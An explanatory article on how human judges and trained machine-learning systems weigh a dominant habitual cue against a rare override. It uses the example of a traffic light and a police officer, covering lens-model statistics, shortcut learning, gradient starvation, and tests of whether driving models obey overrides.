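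Researchers have also tried replacing judges with linear models of their own judgements, a method called *bootstrapping*. The model applies the judge's usual weights consistently, so its achievement is G·R_e. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data this averaged 0.64, against 0.55 for the people. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) also found that the models did better. At the junction, though, bootstrapping would lower achievement from 1 to 0.98, because a model of the obedient system that has only the light as a cue always follows the light. Bootstrapping removes everything that the listed cues don't explain, which here includes the overrides.

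### Accuracy when the cue is present

*Take-the-best*, a simple decision rule, uses a different measure of validity. In *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*, Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008) illustrate the rule with the question of whether Nuremberg or Leipzig has more inhabitants. A person using the rule checks one cue at a time, starting with the most valid. Both cities have a university, so that cue doesn't help. If the next cue is whether the city has a football team, and only Nuremberg has one, the person chooses Nuremberg. They then stop searching, so the remaining cues can't change the answer, however many favor Leipzig.

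For this rule, a cue's validity is the probability that it gives the right answer when it distinguishes between the options. Cases where it doesn't distinguish between them are excluded, so rarity no longer makes a cue look weak. The nearest equivalent at the junction is the cue's accuracy when it is present.

| Measure | Light | Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the correct action, all crossings | 0.98 | 0.10 |
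| Standardised weight | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy when the cue is present | 99% | 100% |
| Accuracy in conflict cases | 0% | 100% |

Ranking the cues by accuracy when present puts the officer first, so the rule is to obey the officer if there is one and otherwise follow the light. Katsikopoulos and colleagues call this kind of rule a *fast-and-frugal tree*, a short series of questions, each of which can decide the outcome. They describe one that paediatricians designed to decide whether a child with pneumonia needs a certain kind of antibiotic. Under this rule, the child gets the antibiotic only if they have had a fever for more than two days and are over three years old. The tree identified 72% of the children at high risk of the relevant infection, while a statistical model that always weighed both cues identified 75%.

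But the officer's lead over the light is only one percentage point. If the system misreads some gestures, so that its reading of the officer is right only 98% of the time, the light ranks first at 99%. Since the light is always red or green, it always gives an answer, and the rule never uses the officer. To avoid this, the system has to rank the cues by how often each is right when they disagree. In the 100 crossings with an officer, the system's reading of the officer is right 98 times and the light is never right.

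People don't seem to adopt rules like take-the-best very readily. According to Scholten and colleagues, experiments have found a majority using it only in tightly constrained tasks, where looking up a cue had a cost, the cues appeared one after another and participants received feedback. In other tasks, most people weighed and added the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth likewise found that achievement was lowest, at 0.51, in environments where each cue outweighed all the lesser ones combined, compared with 0.66 where all cues deserved equal weight. The dominant cues in those environments were not necessarily rare, so the comparison shows that people have trouble with dominant cues in general but is weak evidence about overrides.

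### Broken legs and stop items

In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of clinicians with those of statistical formulas. The formulas usually did at least as well, but Meehl described a case in which a person should beat the formula. A formula predicts from someone's habits that they will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that they have just broken a leg. The formula has no term for broken legs, because they are too rare to have appeared in the data. The observer should ignore the formula and predict that the person will stay at home.

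Meehl used the term *stop items* for facts that outweigh any combination of other factors. An officer's raised palm is a stop item, so a driver should not go even if the light is green, the junction is empty and impatient drivers are queuing behind.

A broken leg is usually a stop item too, but the two ideas differ. A broken leg is a problem for the formula because the formula omits it, whereas a stop item can be on the list and still have too little weight. Adding the officer to a system's inputs therefore fixes only the omission, and the system must also give the officer priority.

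People who are allowed to make exceptions may see broken legs too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote in a 1989 article, quoted by CogSci Summaries, that clinicians "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'". These mistaken exceptions are equivalent to false overrides at the junction.

Overriding a formula's yes-or-no prediction means giving the opposite answer, so overrides improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the person picks out. Suppose a formula is right 70% of the time, and someone overrides it in 10 cases out of 100, chosen no better than at random. On average, the overrides correct three errors and create seven, so accuracy falls from 70% to 66%.

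### Do people find too many broken legs?

Dawes and colleagues describe two experiments that tested this directly. In one, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people which of several baseball players had won the Most Valuable Player award in a given year. They told participants, correctly, that the player whose team had finished highest in the standings won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 correct answers. Both experts and non-experts averaged fewer than that, and the experts did worse, although they were more likely to remember who had actually won. The experts also reported using the rule less often.

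In the other experiment, Goldberg (1968) gave experts a simple rule for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis from the results of a personality test. The experts' judgements were less accurate than the rule. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had studied this kind of override in only a few settings.

Dawes also tested exceptions on a university admissions committee in Oregon that had agreed to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores were too low. Without telling the other members, Dawes passed on to them any rejected applicant who seemed to have some special strength. For each of these applicants, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength, so the strengths, though real, were not stop items, and none of the applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission.

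Comparisons of people and formulas provide indirect evidence. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the clinicians in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula, and more. If that extra information had often contained broken legs that they could recognise, they should have outperformed the formula more often.

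Katsikopoulos and colleagues see the extra information as a burden. The formulas often received a few preselected predictors, while the clinicians had to find the relevant facts among many irrelevant ones. Clinicians also rarely learn how their cases turned out, so it is hard for them to tell which exceptions are genuine. This explains the clinicians' poor results without showing that people are bad at overrides in general. Some overrides don't have to be learned from experience, such as the rule drivers follow that a police officer outranks a traffic light.

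Blattberg and Hoch (1990) recommended combining the two methods in business forecasts, giving equal weight to the formula and the manager, because managers had information that the formula lacked. Dawes and colleagues reply that it is better to put such information into the formula and see whether it helps. They cite a comparison in which a hospital doctor who had examined the patients made better predictions than a scoring system for the critically ill. A later version of the scoring system outperformed such judgements.

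That reply works for an exception that occurs often enough to measure. It works less well for one that nobody has recorded before, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. Somebody then has to add the exception by hand or leave room for human judgement. The evidence favours leaving very little room for judgement where exceptions are a matter of opinion, as in psychiatric diagnosis or graduate admissions. It is much less relevant to signals whose authority is fixed by a public rule.

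### Lens model studies of AI judgements

Few researchers seem to have applied the lens model to AI, but two papers from 2026 do so directly. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) compared ten language models with the European Court of Human Rights. They took 1,000 of the court's decisions on the right to a fair trial, described each case with 45 yes-or-no cues, and estimated how much weight the court and each model gave to every cue. They then measured how similar each model's weights were to the court's, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposed) to 1 (proportional).

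The similarity between the models' weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and models with more similar weights also made more accurate predictions. In a second study, of a bank's credit decisions, accuracy was much less informative about how the models differed. One model approved 5.5% of applicants and was right in 52.5% of cases, while another approved 68% and was right in 48.3%.

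Comparing weights is therefore more informative than comparing accuracy, but it can also miss an override. Weller and Barkett standardised their cues. If the weights at the junction were standardised in the same way, a system that gives officers no weight would have a similarity of 0.98 to the correct policy on their measure.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, also separated recognising a cue from using it, though without the lens model equation. They gave 13 language models conflicting reports from two sources, one with a better record of accuracy, and then swapped the records. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records had no effect on its choices. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol always identified the more reliable source and always switched to it when the records were swapped.

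These choices had no single right answer. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the question, 11 of the 13 models, including Qwen3.8-27B, answered correctly at least 96% of the time. The other two, which were the smallest, often failed to give a valid answer. A model can therefore follow a decisive cue even if it makes little use of the relative reliability of two sources.

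Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, divides the lens in two. The first lens is the step from the text to the model's internal representation, and the second is the step from that representation to the answer. This division closely matches the one between recognition failure and precedence failure. To examine the first step, Laubrock trained *probes*, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

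Laubrock tested six models before and after *post-training*, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. One task was to judge whether statements, some containing a negation, were true. Probes could detect whether a statement was true almost perfectly in every model, but several models did not use this information in their answers until they were post-trained. On another task, telling human writing from AI writing, post-training made the answers worse on average, although the probes still worked well.

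Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to one model's training data. Its answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it now tended to rate the human ones as more likely to be AI-written than the AI ones.

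## Why does training favour the habitual cue?

Training adjusts a system to make fewer mistakes on average, and following the habitual cue is usually the quickest way to do that. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified the pictures by location rather than shape. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared in other places.

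This is *shortcut learning*. Shape and location both give the right answer for every training picture, so nothing in the data favours one over the other. The junction data, by contrast, do contain evidence against the habitual rule, because a system that always follows the light is wrong in 100 of the 10,000 crossings. A model small enough to calculate by hand shows why training can be so slow to use those 100 cases.

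### Training on the junction

*Logistic regression* multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. With the coding from the lens model example (+1 for go, −1 for stop, 0 for no officer), the total is

s = w_light × light + w_officer × officer,

and the probability that going is right is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Both weights start at zero, so at first the model gives every answer a probability of 50%.

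*Gradient descent* works out how a small change in each weight would affect the model's average error, then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this many times. In logistic regression, each crossing pushes on a weight by

(1 − probability of the correct action) × correct action × cue.

A confident mistake changes the cues' weights a lot, while a confident right answer changes them almost not at all. A crossing does not change the weight of a cue that was absent.

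At the start, every crossing pushes on the light's weight with a strength of 0.5, upwards in 9,900 crossings and downwards in 100, so the average push is 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. Only 100 crossings push on the officer's weight, so its average push is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The first push on the light's weight is therefore 98 times as strong as the first push on the officer's.

A model that receives no information about the officer settles at 99% confidence in the light, which corresponds to a weight of ln 99, or about 4.6. At that point, each ordinary crossing raises the weight by 0.01 and each conflict case lowers it by 0.99. There are 99 times as many ordinary crossings, so the changes cancel out.

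A model that can see the officer keeps learning. The table shows what happens if each step changes each weight by its full average push.

| Steps | Light's weight | Officer's weight | Probability of the correct action, ordinary crossing | Same, conflict case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 62% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.08 | 90% | 11% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 98% | 4% |
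| 640 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 99.6% | 71% |

The model first gets worse at conflict cases, because its growing weight on the light applies to them too. It recovers only when its weight on the officer exceeds its weight on the light, after about 640 steps. Its overall accuracy is 99% from the first step until then, and 100% afterwards.

With clean data, in which the model reads both cues correctly and every recorded action is right, nothing prevents this recovery. Errors in conflict cases keep increasing the officer's weight. With enough training, the error falls towards zero and the officer's weight approaches twice the light's, which gives the rule from the lens model example, light + 2 × officer.

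### What can prevent the override from winning

The simplest obstacle is stopping too soon. Accuracy stops improving for more than 600 steps, so a developer who relies on it could reasonably conclude that the model had finished learning and end training. The *loss*, the average error that gradient descent reduces, is only slightly more informative, because following the light with 99% confidence already removes 92% of the initial loss.

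Another obstacle is a *weight penalty*, also called weight decay, which developers often add to keep a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. It adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so a large weight is worth keeping only if it reduces errors enough to offset its penalty. An override needs two large weights, and the officer's weight helps in only 1% of crossings. If λ is greater than about 0.0011, the weights that minimise the total loss have the officer's weight below the light's, and the model follows the light in every conflict case however long it trains. If officers appear in only 1 in 10,000 crossings, a penalty 200 times weaker has the same effect.

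The officer may also be hard to detect. Suppose the model receives the officer's signal at a tenth of its normal strength. The gradient on the officer's weight is then ten times smaller, and each unit of weight has a tenth of the effect, so learning is about 100 times slower. The officer's signal outweighs the habitual cue after roughly 66,000 steps. If the model misses some officers entirely, training can't correct its errors at those crossings, because their inputs are identical to those of ordinary crossings.

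### Gradient starvation

In larger networks, one cue can also slow the learning of another. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect *gradient starvation*. They considered a class whose members all share a common feature, while only a fraction λ (here a frequency, not a penalty) also have a rare one. Neither feature occurs outside the class, so either would be enough to identify it. If training stops when the network reaches a confidence of 1 − δ, then under their assumptions its confidence in an example that has only the rare feature is at most

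1/(1 + ((1 − δ)/δ)^(−λ)).

If the rare feature occurs in 10% of the class and training stops at 99.99% confidence, this limit is 72%. If it occurs in only 1%, the limit is 52%, barely better than chance. The common feature already gives the right answer in every training example, so the network stops making the errors that would have taught it about the rare one.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after making the dogs brighter and the cats darker. It classified all the altered pictures correctly, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. The difference in brightness was enough to eliminate errors during training, so the network learned little about the animals.

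Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the effect generally: one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They also showed that a small change in the data can cause it. Their network had to separate two curved, interlocking groups of points. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a nearly straight boundary could just separate the groups, the network stopped using one of the two coordinates. Longer training, weight decay and several other standard techniques did not restore its use.

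In the junction example, gradient starvation limits what the model learns from officers who agree with the light. Once the model is 99% confident in the light, an officer who waves cars through on green produces a gradient of only 0.01 on the officer's weight, compared with 0.99 for an officer who stops them. A system could therefore see many officers in training and learn almost nothing from them if they mostly agreed with the light. It can still learn from cases where the two conflict, because the light gives the wrong answer there and the error remains.

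A more recent result suggests that a strong habit can even help a network learn the true rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to decide whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. The networks had two layers and two attention heads (units that select which inputs to use). Of 30 such networks, 23 learned the true rule when the shortcut was right in 90% of the training examples, but none did when it was right in half of them and so carried no information.

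Their explanation starts from the same imbalance as the junction calculation. The networks quickly became confident in the shortcut, so the examples that agreed with it produced very small gradients. By the end of training, the contradicting examples produced gradients about 17 times as large. This difference seems to have driven the networks to reorganise, although Chou and Hoang describe the evidence as correlational.

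The result depended on network size, however. Of 30 networks with one layer and one head, 10 learned the true rule when the shortcut was uninformative, and none did when it was right 90% of the time. Chou and Hoang suggest that such a network is too small to learn both rules, but on one of their four tasks a one-layer network did better than any two-layer one. Stronger weight decay made networks more likely to lose the true rule after learning it. Of the 30 larger networks, 21 learned the rule, and 15 of those later lost it. At the junction only 1% of cases contradict the habit, compared with 10% here, so these results are at best a reason to think that a larger network could learn an override without losing the habit. They also complicate the case for balancing the training data, a remedy that Chou and Hoang did not test directly.

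### How well a cue predicts, and how easily a network extracts it

The officer at a tenth of normal strength is as informative as before but takes much longer to learn. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, found a similar difference in learning speed between two cues. They made small black-and-white images in three classes, which could be identified either by where the dots tended to lie or by a combination of three symbols, such as two crosses and a plus sign. Networks needed about 95 passes through the data to learn the dots alone and about 850 to learn the symbols alone.

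After training on images with both cues, a typical network classified 96% of images correctly from the dots alone and 33% from the symbols alone, which is no better than guessing. Wolnitza and Dellen then gave 23% of the images a misleading pattern of dots. After training on this altered set, the same kind of network scored 77% on the dots alone and 85% on the symbols alone. It also learned the symbols, the harder cue, once the dots alone could no longer remove nearly all of its errors.

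In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these two properties *predictivity*, which is how reliably a cue indicates the right label, and *availability*, which is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input. They created data in which the more predictive cue was right 90% of the time. They made the other cue more available by amplifying it, and compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data.

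When both cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias. Linear networks, whose layers only add and scale their inputs, were nearly unbiased, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. In the junction model, which is linear, low availability only delayed the override, but in a nonlinear network it can affect which cue the trained system relies on.

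Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off mathematically for a simplified two-layer network. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product a × μ, where a is the cue's amplification and μ measures how far apart the two classes are on that cue. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. On this theory, the network is more sensitive to the 85% cue once that cue's amplification exceeds about 1.24 times that of the 90% cue.

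Hermann and colleagues found similar results with photographs. They trained networks to classify land and water birds, using images in which the background usually matched the type of bird. The networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour all improved accuracy when bird and background conflicted. Small size in the image could also cause trouble with overrides, since an officer's hand fills very few pixels at the distance where a car needs to begin braking.

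A cue's availability and its correlation with the label are hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how strongly a shortcut correlated with the label and found that its availability rose with the correlation. Rarity complicates this further, because the cues in Hermann and colleagues' data were present in every example, whereas the officer is always right when present but absent from 99% of crossings. Low correlation over all crossings and difficulty of detection can therefore both slow the learning of the same cue.

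### Simplicity bias

"Follow the light" is also a simpler rule than "follow the light unless an officer signals otherwise". Networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, which is called *simplicity bias*. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), Shah and colleagues traced shortcut learning to this bias in 2020. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reviews evidence of the bias in both shallow networks and deep transformers, and notes that larger networks often favour simple solutions even though they could represent complex ones.

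Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned the idea into a prediction about how much data a network needs. They treat learning as compression. The cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on N training examples. A complicated rule is worth its extra description only if it saves enough bits per example, so the changeover comes at

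N = extra bits to describe the better rule / bits it saves per example.

At the junction, a model that follows the light with 99% confidence needs an average of 0.081 bits per crossing to record the correct action, and a perfect rule needs none. Suppose that describing how to recognise and obey an officer takes 10,000 extra bits (an invented figure). The perfect rule then saves more bits than it adds after about 124,000 crossings. If officers are present in only 1 crossing in 10,000, the saving falls to 0.0015 bits per crossing, and it takes about 6.8 million crossings to make up for the extra 10,000 bits.

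Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as low or high. Colour was a simple but unreliable cue, while the digit's shape was more complicated but better. They varied the number of training images and recorded when the networks began to rely more on shape. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed changeover points correlated at 0.976, although real networks shifted gradually rather than all at once.

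More data was not always better. In another version, each image carried a small watermark that helped show which of several sources it came from. With enough images, networks learned to combine the watermark with the digit, which improved their predictions but could fail on images from a new source. This third rule has the same mathematical form as the switching model. Such a rule is risky for a digit classifier but suits a driver who must infer whether an officer is in charge.

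Training's preference for the simpler rule doesn't make that rule more likely to be correct. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory proves a link between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models, but recent explanations of neural networks rely on the simplicity of an individual model, where no such proof exists. Simplicity bias may describe what networks do without justifying it. The simple rule is wrong, for example, at a junction where an officer is directing traffic.

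### How reliable the cue is early in training

If a network's habits depend on what it learns first, making the easy cue less reliable early in training might keep the network from relying on it. Park, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (June 2026). Every training image had a texture, and *cue precision* is the share of those images in which the texture matched the correct label. On images whose texture pointed to the wrong class, they measured how often the network gave the correct answer (*conflict accuracy*) and how often it gave the texture's answer (*texture choice*).

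The first of their four studies used four shapes and four textures, and the task was to name the shape. After normal training, in which texture was highly predictive of shape, a small convolutional network (a standard type for images) was right on 89.4% of images like those in training, but its conflict accuracy was only 5.6%. Another copy, which began training with random textures, was right on 87.7% of ordinary images and had a conflict accuracy of 81.2%. A small vision transformer had a conflict accuracy of 3.8% after normal training, and 64.3% when it started on a mixture of images that emphasised structure, such as outlines.

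The second study used handwritten digits with a texture in the strokes. Networks trained first at one level of cue precision, then for one *epoch*, or pass through the data, on images with a strong texture cue. After this second stage, a small convolutional network had a conflict accuracy of 63.3% if it had started at 25% precision, 12.5% if it had started at 75%, and 3.2% if it had started at 100%. An attention-based network was more robust, but its accuracy was also lower after starting at 100% (48.0%) than after starting at 25% (95.4%).

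In the third study, Park and colleagues kept the image-processing part fixed and trained only a simple classifier on the resulting representation. They averaged the results across ten such representations, including raw pixels and the outputs of several large pretrained networks. The fourth study used the same method with seven representations and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with a texture laid over each one.

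| Texture matches label in training | Digits: conflict accuracy | Digits: texture choice | Photographs: conflict accuracy | Photographs: texture choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 58.9% | 5.1% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 56.8% | 9.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 17.4% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100%, degraded images | 3.8% | 79.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 97.5% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

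Classifiers trained on degraded images still relied on the texture as long as it predicted the label. With photographs, they did even worse on conflicts than classifiers trained on clear images. Overall skill alone does not explain the difference. With one pretrained representation, training at 50% precision and training on degraded images both gave about 89% accuracy on ordinary images, but conflict accuracies of 72.5% and 3.7%, respectively. The results for 10%, 75% and 100% precision also stayed in the same order when the overlaid texture was much fainter or stronger.

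The steepest fall is between 75% and 100%, and the experiments tested nothing between those values. The traffic light, at 99%, lies in that gap. The training data contain no conflict cases for a classifier to learn from at 100% but a few at 99%, and the experiments do not show how much difference those few make.

The fourth study also trained two whole networks on the photographs. Before any further training, networks that had started at 10% precision averaged 30.5% conflict accuracy, against 8.8% for those that had started at 75%. Park and colleagues then fine-tuned all the networks on images in which texture was again highly predictive. Starting at 10% precision delayed their reliance on texture but didn't prevent it. The 10% group's conflict accuracy fell to 4.7% after one epoch, and every group's was zero after 48.

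The junction model shows how an override can be lost this way. After 1,000 steps on the mixed data, its weights are 5.5 for the light and 6.4 for the officer, so it stops when an officer tells it to. Suppose it then trains only on crossings without officers. The officer's weight doesn't change, because the cue is absent, while the light's weight keeps growing. After about 350 more steps, the light's weight overtakes the officer's, and the model goes back to driving through when an officer tells it to stop.

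Park and colleagues used artificial textures and wanted networks to ignore them, but a driver has to keep using traffic lights, so making the lights unreliable throughout training would be a poor remedy. The fine-tuning result carries over more easily, since developers often keep training a system on ordinary cases.

### Is a traffic light a shortcut?

Informally, a shortcut is a cue that works on familiar data and fails elsewhere. It is unclear whether that includes a cue that is right 99% of the time and that the system should use. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, May 2026) gives a more precise definition. A *core feature* takes the same value for two inputs exactly when they have the same correct label. Whether another feature is a shortcut depends on how a particular model treats pairs of inputs on which it and the core feature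 disagree.

The *shortcut bias* compares a model's reliance on a feature A with its reliance on a core feature B, using two sets of input pairs. Pairs in the first set differ in A but have the same B, and pairs in the second differ in B but have the same A. Each set's score is the share of pairs in which the model gives both inputs the same answer, minus the share in which both inputs have the same true label. The score is S_A for the first set and S_B for the second. Feature A is a shortcut relative to B if S_A < S_B, and the shortcut bias is (S_B − S_A)/2.

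At the junction, A is the light and B is the action that the traffic rules require. Every pair in either set then contains one ordinary crossing and one conflict case. For example, one pair has a green light with no officer and a red light with an officer waving traffic on. The lights differ, but the correct action is the same. A system that follows only the light gives different answers, so S_A = −1. By the same reasoning, S_B = 1, and the shortcut bias is 1, the highest possible value, even though the system is 99% accurate. A system that is always right has a bias of 0.

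More generally, if a system makes no mistakes in ordinary crossings, its shortcut bias equals the share of conflict cases in which it follows the light, however rare officers are. The definition therefore suits a cue that is normally right, because the light counts as a shortcut only for a system that follows it even when an officer contradicts it.

This measure works less well when a system follows the habitual cue too little rather than too much. A system that always obeys officers but misreads 1% of lights when no officer is there has an S_A of −0.01 and an S_B of 0.01. The light therefore counts as a shortcut with a bias of 0.01, although the system's only mistakes come from failing to follow the light. False overrides have the same effect. Li and colleagues also prove that whenever a core feature exists and a model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, some shortcut must exist. A positive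 bias is therefore weak evidence of a habit unless it is large or the errors occur in conflict cases.

The definition also leaves the officer's signal out of the comparison. Li and colleagues require a feature to have as many values as there are labels. There are two labels here, but the officer can signal stop, signal go or be absent. The core feature therefore has to be the complete rule for combining the officer's signal with the light, so an analyst must already know which cue should take priority.

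Li and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to study which features training reinforces, treating the training examples as players that push the network towards the core feature or the shortcut. In their analysis, training favours the shortcut when each step uses all the data, and the core feature when each step uses a small random batch. Smaller batches also reduced shortcut bias in their experiment with coloured digits. The proof assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the two features. This is a strong assumption for an override, where the system has to use one cue to decide whether the other applies.

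## How can one test whether a system follows an override?

Testing whether a system follows an override requires conflict cases, which the tester usually has to create because they are rare in ordinary driving. A car that stops at a green light when an officer raises a palm may be responding to the gesture, or it may stop for anybody standing in the road. To find out which, the tester has to compare conflict cases with scenes that differ from them in one respect.

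### Six test conditions

| Condition | Example at the junction | Correct response | Step it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual cue alone | Green or red light, nobody directing traffic | Follow the light | None (baseline) |
| Override cue alone | Lights out, officer signals stop or go | Obey the officer | Recognition |
| Both agree | Green light, officer waves traffic on | Go | Recognition |
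| Both conflict | Green light, officer signals stop; or red light, officer waves traffic on | Obey the officer | Precedence |
| Look-alike | Green light, pedestrian raises a hand to hail a taxi | Follow the light | Validity |
| After the override | Green light, officer has walked away | Follow the light | Release |

When the lights are out, half of the officer's signals should mean "go". Otherwise a car that always stops at a dead traffic light would get a perfect score without looking at the officer. The conflict cases should also include both "stop" and "go" signals, because a car that only becomes cautious near an officer will stop correctly on green but won't move when the officer waves it through a red light. The agreement condition reveals the same fault, since this car also stops when the light and the officer both tell it to go.

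A good look-alike resembles a real override as closely as possible. For example, an officer might raise a hand to greet a colleague or to signal to cross traffic. The poses between two police signals are also useful. *RSC-GestureNet* includes tests on corrupted pose data and on video with low light and motion blur, and a tester could degrade the officer's signal in the same ways.

A test of when the car stops following the override has to continue after the officer's gesture. In some runs the officer should lower both arms but stay in charge, so the override still holds, and in others the officer should leave. A car that goes back to obeying the light while the officer is still in charge has stopped following the override too early, and one that keeps waiting after the officer leaves has followed it for too long.

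### Separating recognition failures from precedence failures

Suppose a self-driving car obeys an officer's signal to stop when the traffic lights are out, but ignores the same signal when the light is green. The car can evidently recognize the signal, so it probably fails at the green light because it gives the light precedence over the officer. If it fails in both conditions, it more likely doesn't recognize the signal.

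If the system can answer questions, the tester can also ask it to identify the signal before asking how it would respond. Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026) used this method in *SafeGesture* with images of six hand gestures. They paired each image with eight short descriptions of a setting, such as a factory floor or a lane of moving traffic, and asked five models to name the gesture and then choose a safety response. A 2024 version of GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response for only 53.3% of the items. When the researchers replaced the image with a correct written description of the gesture, no model improved by more than 3.2 percentage points, so failure to recognize the gestures was not the main problem.

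Some of these errors are still recognition failures, however. For example, a model may see an open palm and not understand that it means "stop". At the junction, it is therefore better to ask four questions: what the person is doing, what the person wants drivers to do, whether that applies to this car, and what the car should do. In a precedence failure, the model answers the first three correctly and the last one incorrectly.

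General-purpose models have often failed at the first two questions. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, 2025) tested how well such models classified traffic gestures on video. Their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall with missed gestures and false alarms, were between 0.14 and 0.39, compared with 0.70 for a baseline that used experts' descriptions.

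Asking the system about the person in the road may draw its attention to a signal it would otherwise have missed, so the tester should also run each scene without questions. The answers may also differ from what the rest of the system has detected. *Commit2Drive* (2026) compared the part of a driving model called ORION that detects hazards with the part that answers questions about them. The two parts disagreed on 12.9% of the video frames scored for hazards, and the answer in words was wrong in 84% of the disagreements that the researchers could score.

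A system's final response also doesn't show whether it noticed a conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that when a document contradicted what language models had learned, some models followed the document without registering any conflict, while others pointed out the conflict and followed the document anyway.

A more reliable method is to change one thing in the scene and see whether the action changes. Cercola, Luo and colleagues did this in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) with Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. At the sites they studied first, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle.

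The researchers considered three possible causes of the collisions: the model did not detect the obstacle, it could not plan a suitable stop, or it detected the obstacle but gave it too little weight in the plan. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal representation whether the obstacle was there, which ruled out the first cause. The researchers then used the obstacle's exact position to steer the planning process, without retraining the model. Collisions in the planned paths fell to 14.5%, so the model could usually plan a safe path.

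That leaves the third cause, which closely resembles a precedence failure. The car's own recent speed took precedence. In a separate set of real driving clips, removing the speed history changed the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras.

The model's written reasoning predicted its actions poorly. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of explanations calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. This is a problem for tests that diagnose errors from a model's explanation. *Drive-P2D* (2026), for example, uses an AI grader that reads the explanation and assigns labels such as faulty logic, invented objects or wrong priorities.

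A single planned path might also exaggerate the danger, because a car can correct its plan as it gets closer. Cercola and colleagues therefore let the model replan repeatedly in 24 reconstructed scenes. Frontal collisions still rose from about one in four runs without the added obstacle to about four in five with it. This did not test overrides, because an obstacle has no authority over the driver, but the same method would work with an officer in place of the obstacle.

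### What to measure

Three measures cover most of what a tester needs to know:

- *Conflict accuracy* is the share of conflict cases in which the system responds correctly.
- The *false-override rate* is the share of cases with no valid override in which the system abandons the habitual cue. It needs separate figures for ordinary cases and look-alikes, because look-alikes are much harder.
- *Release errors* are releases that come too late or too early. Late ones are also false overrides, but counting them separately shows where the fault is.

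The following results are invented. Each system faced 300 cases in each condition.

| Condition | Errors, System A | Errors, System B |
|---|---|---|
| Light alone | 0 | 0 |
| Officer alone | 6 | 6 |
| Both agree | 0 | 0 |
| Both conflict | 150 | 6 |
| Look-alike | 6 | 90 |
| After the override | 0 | 60 |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 91% |

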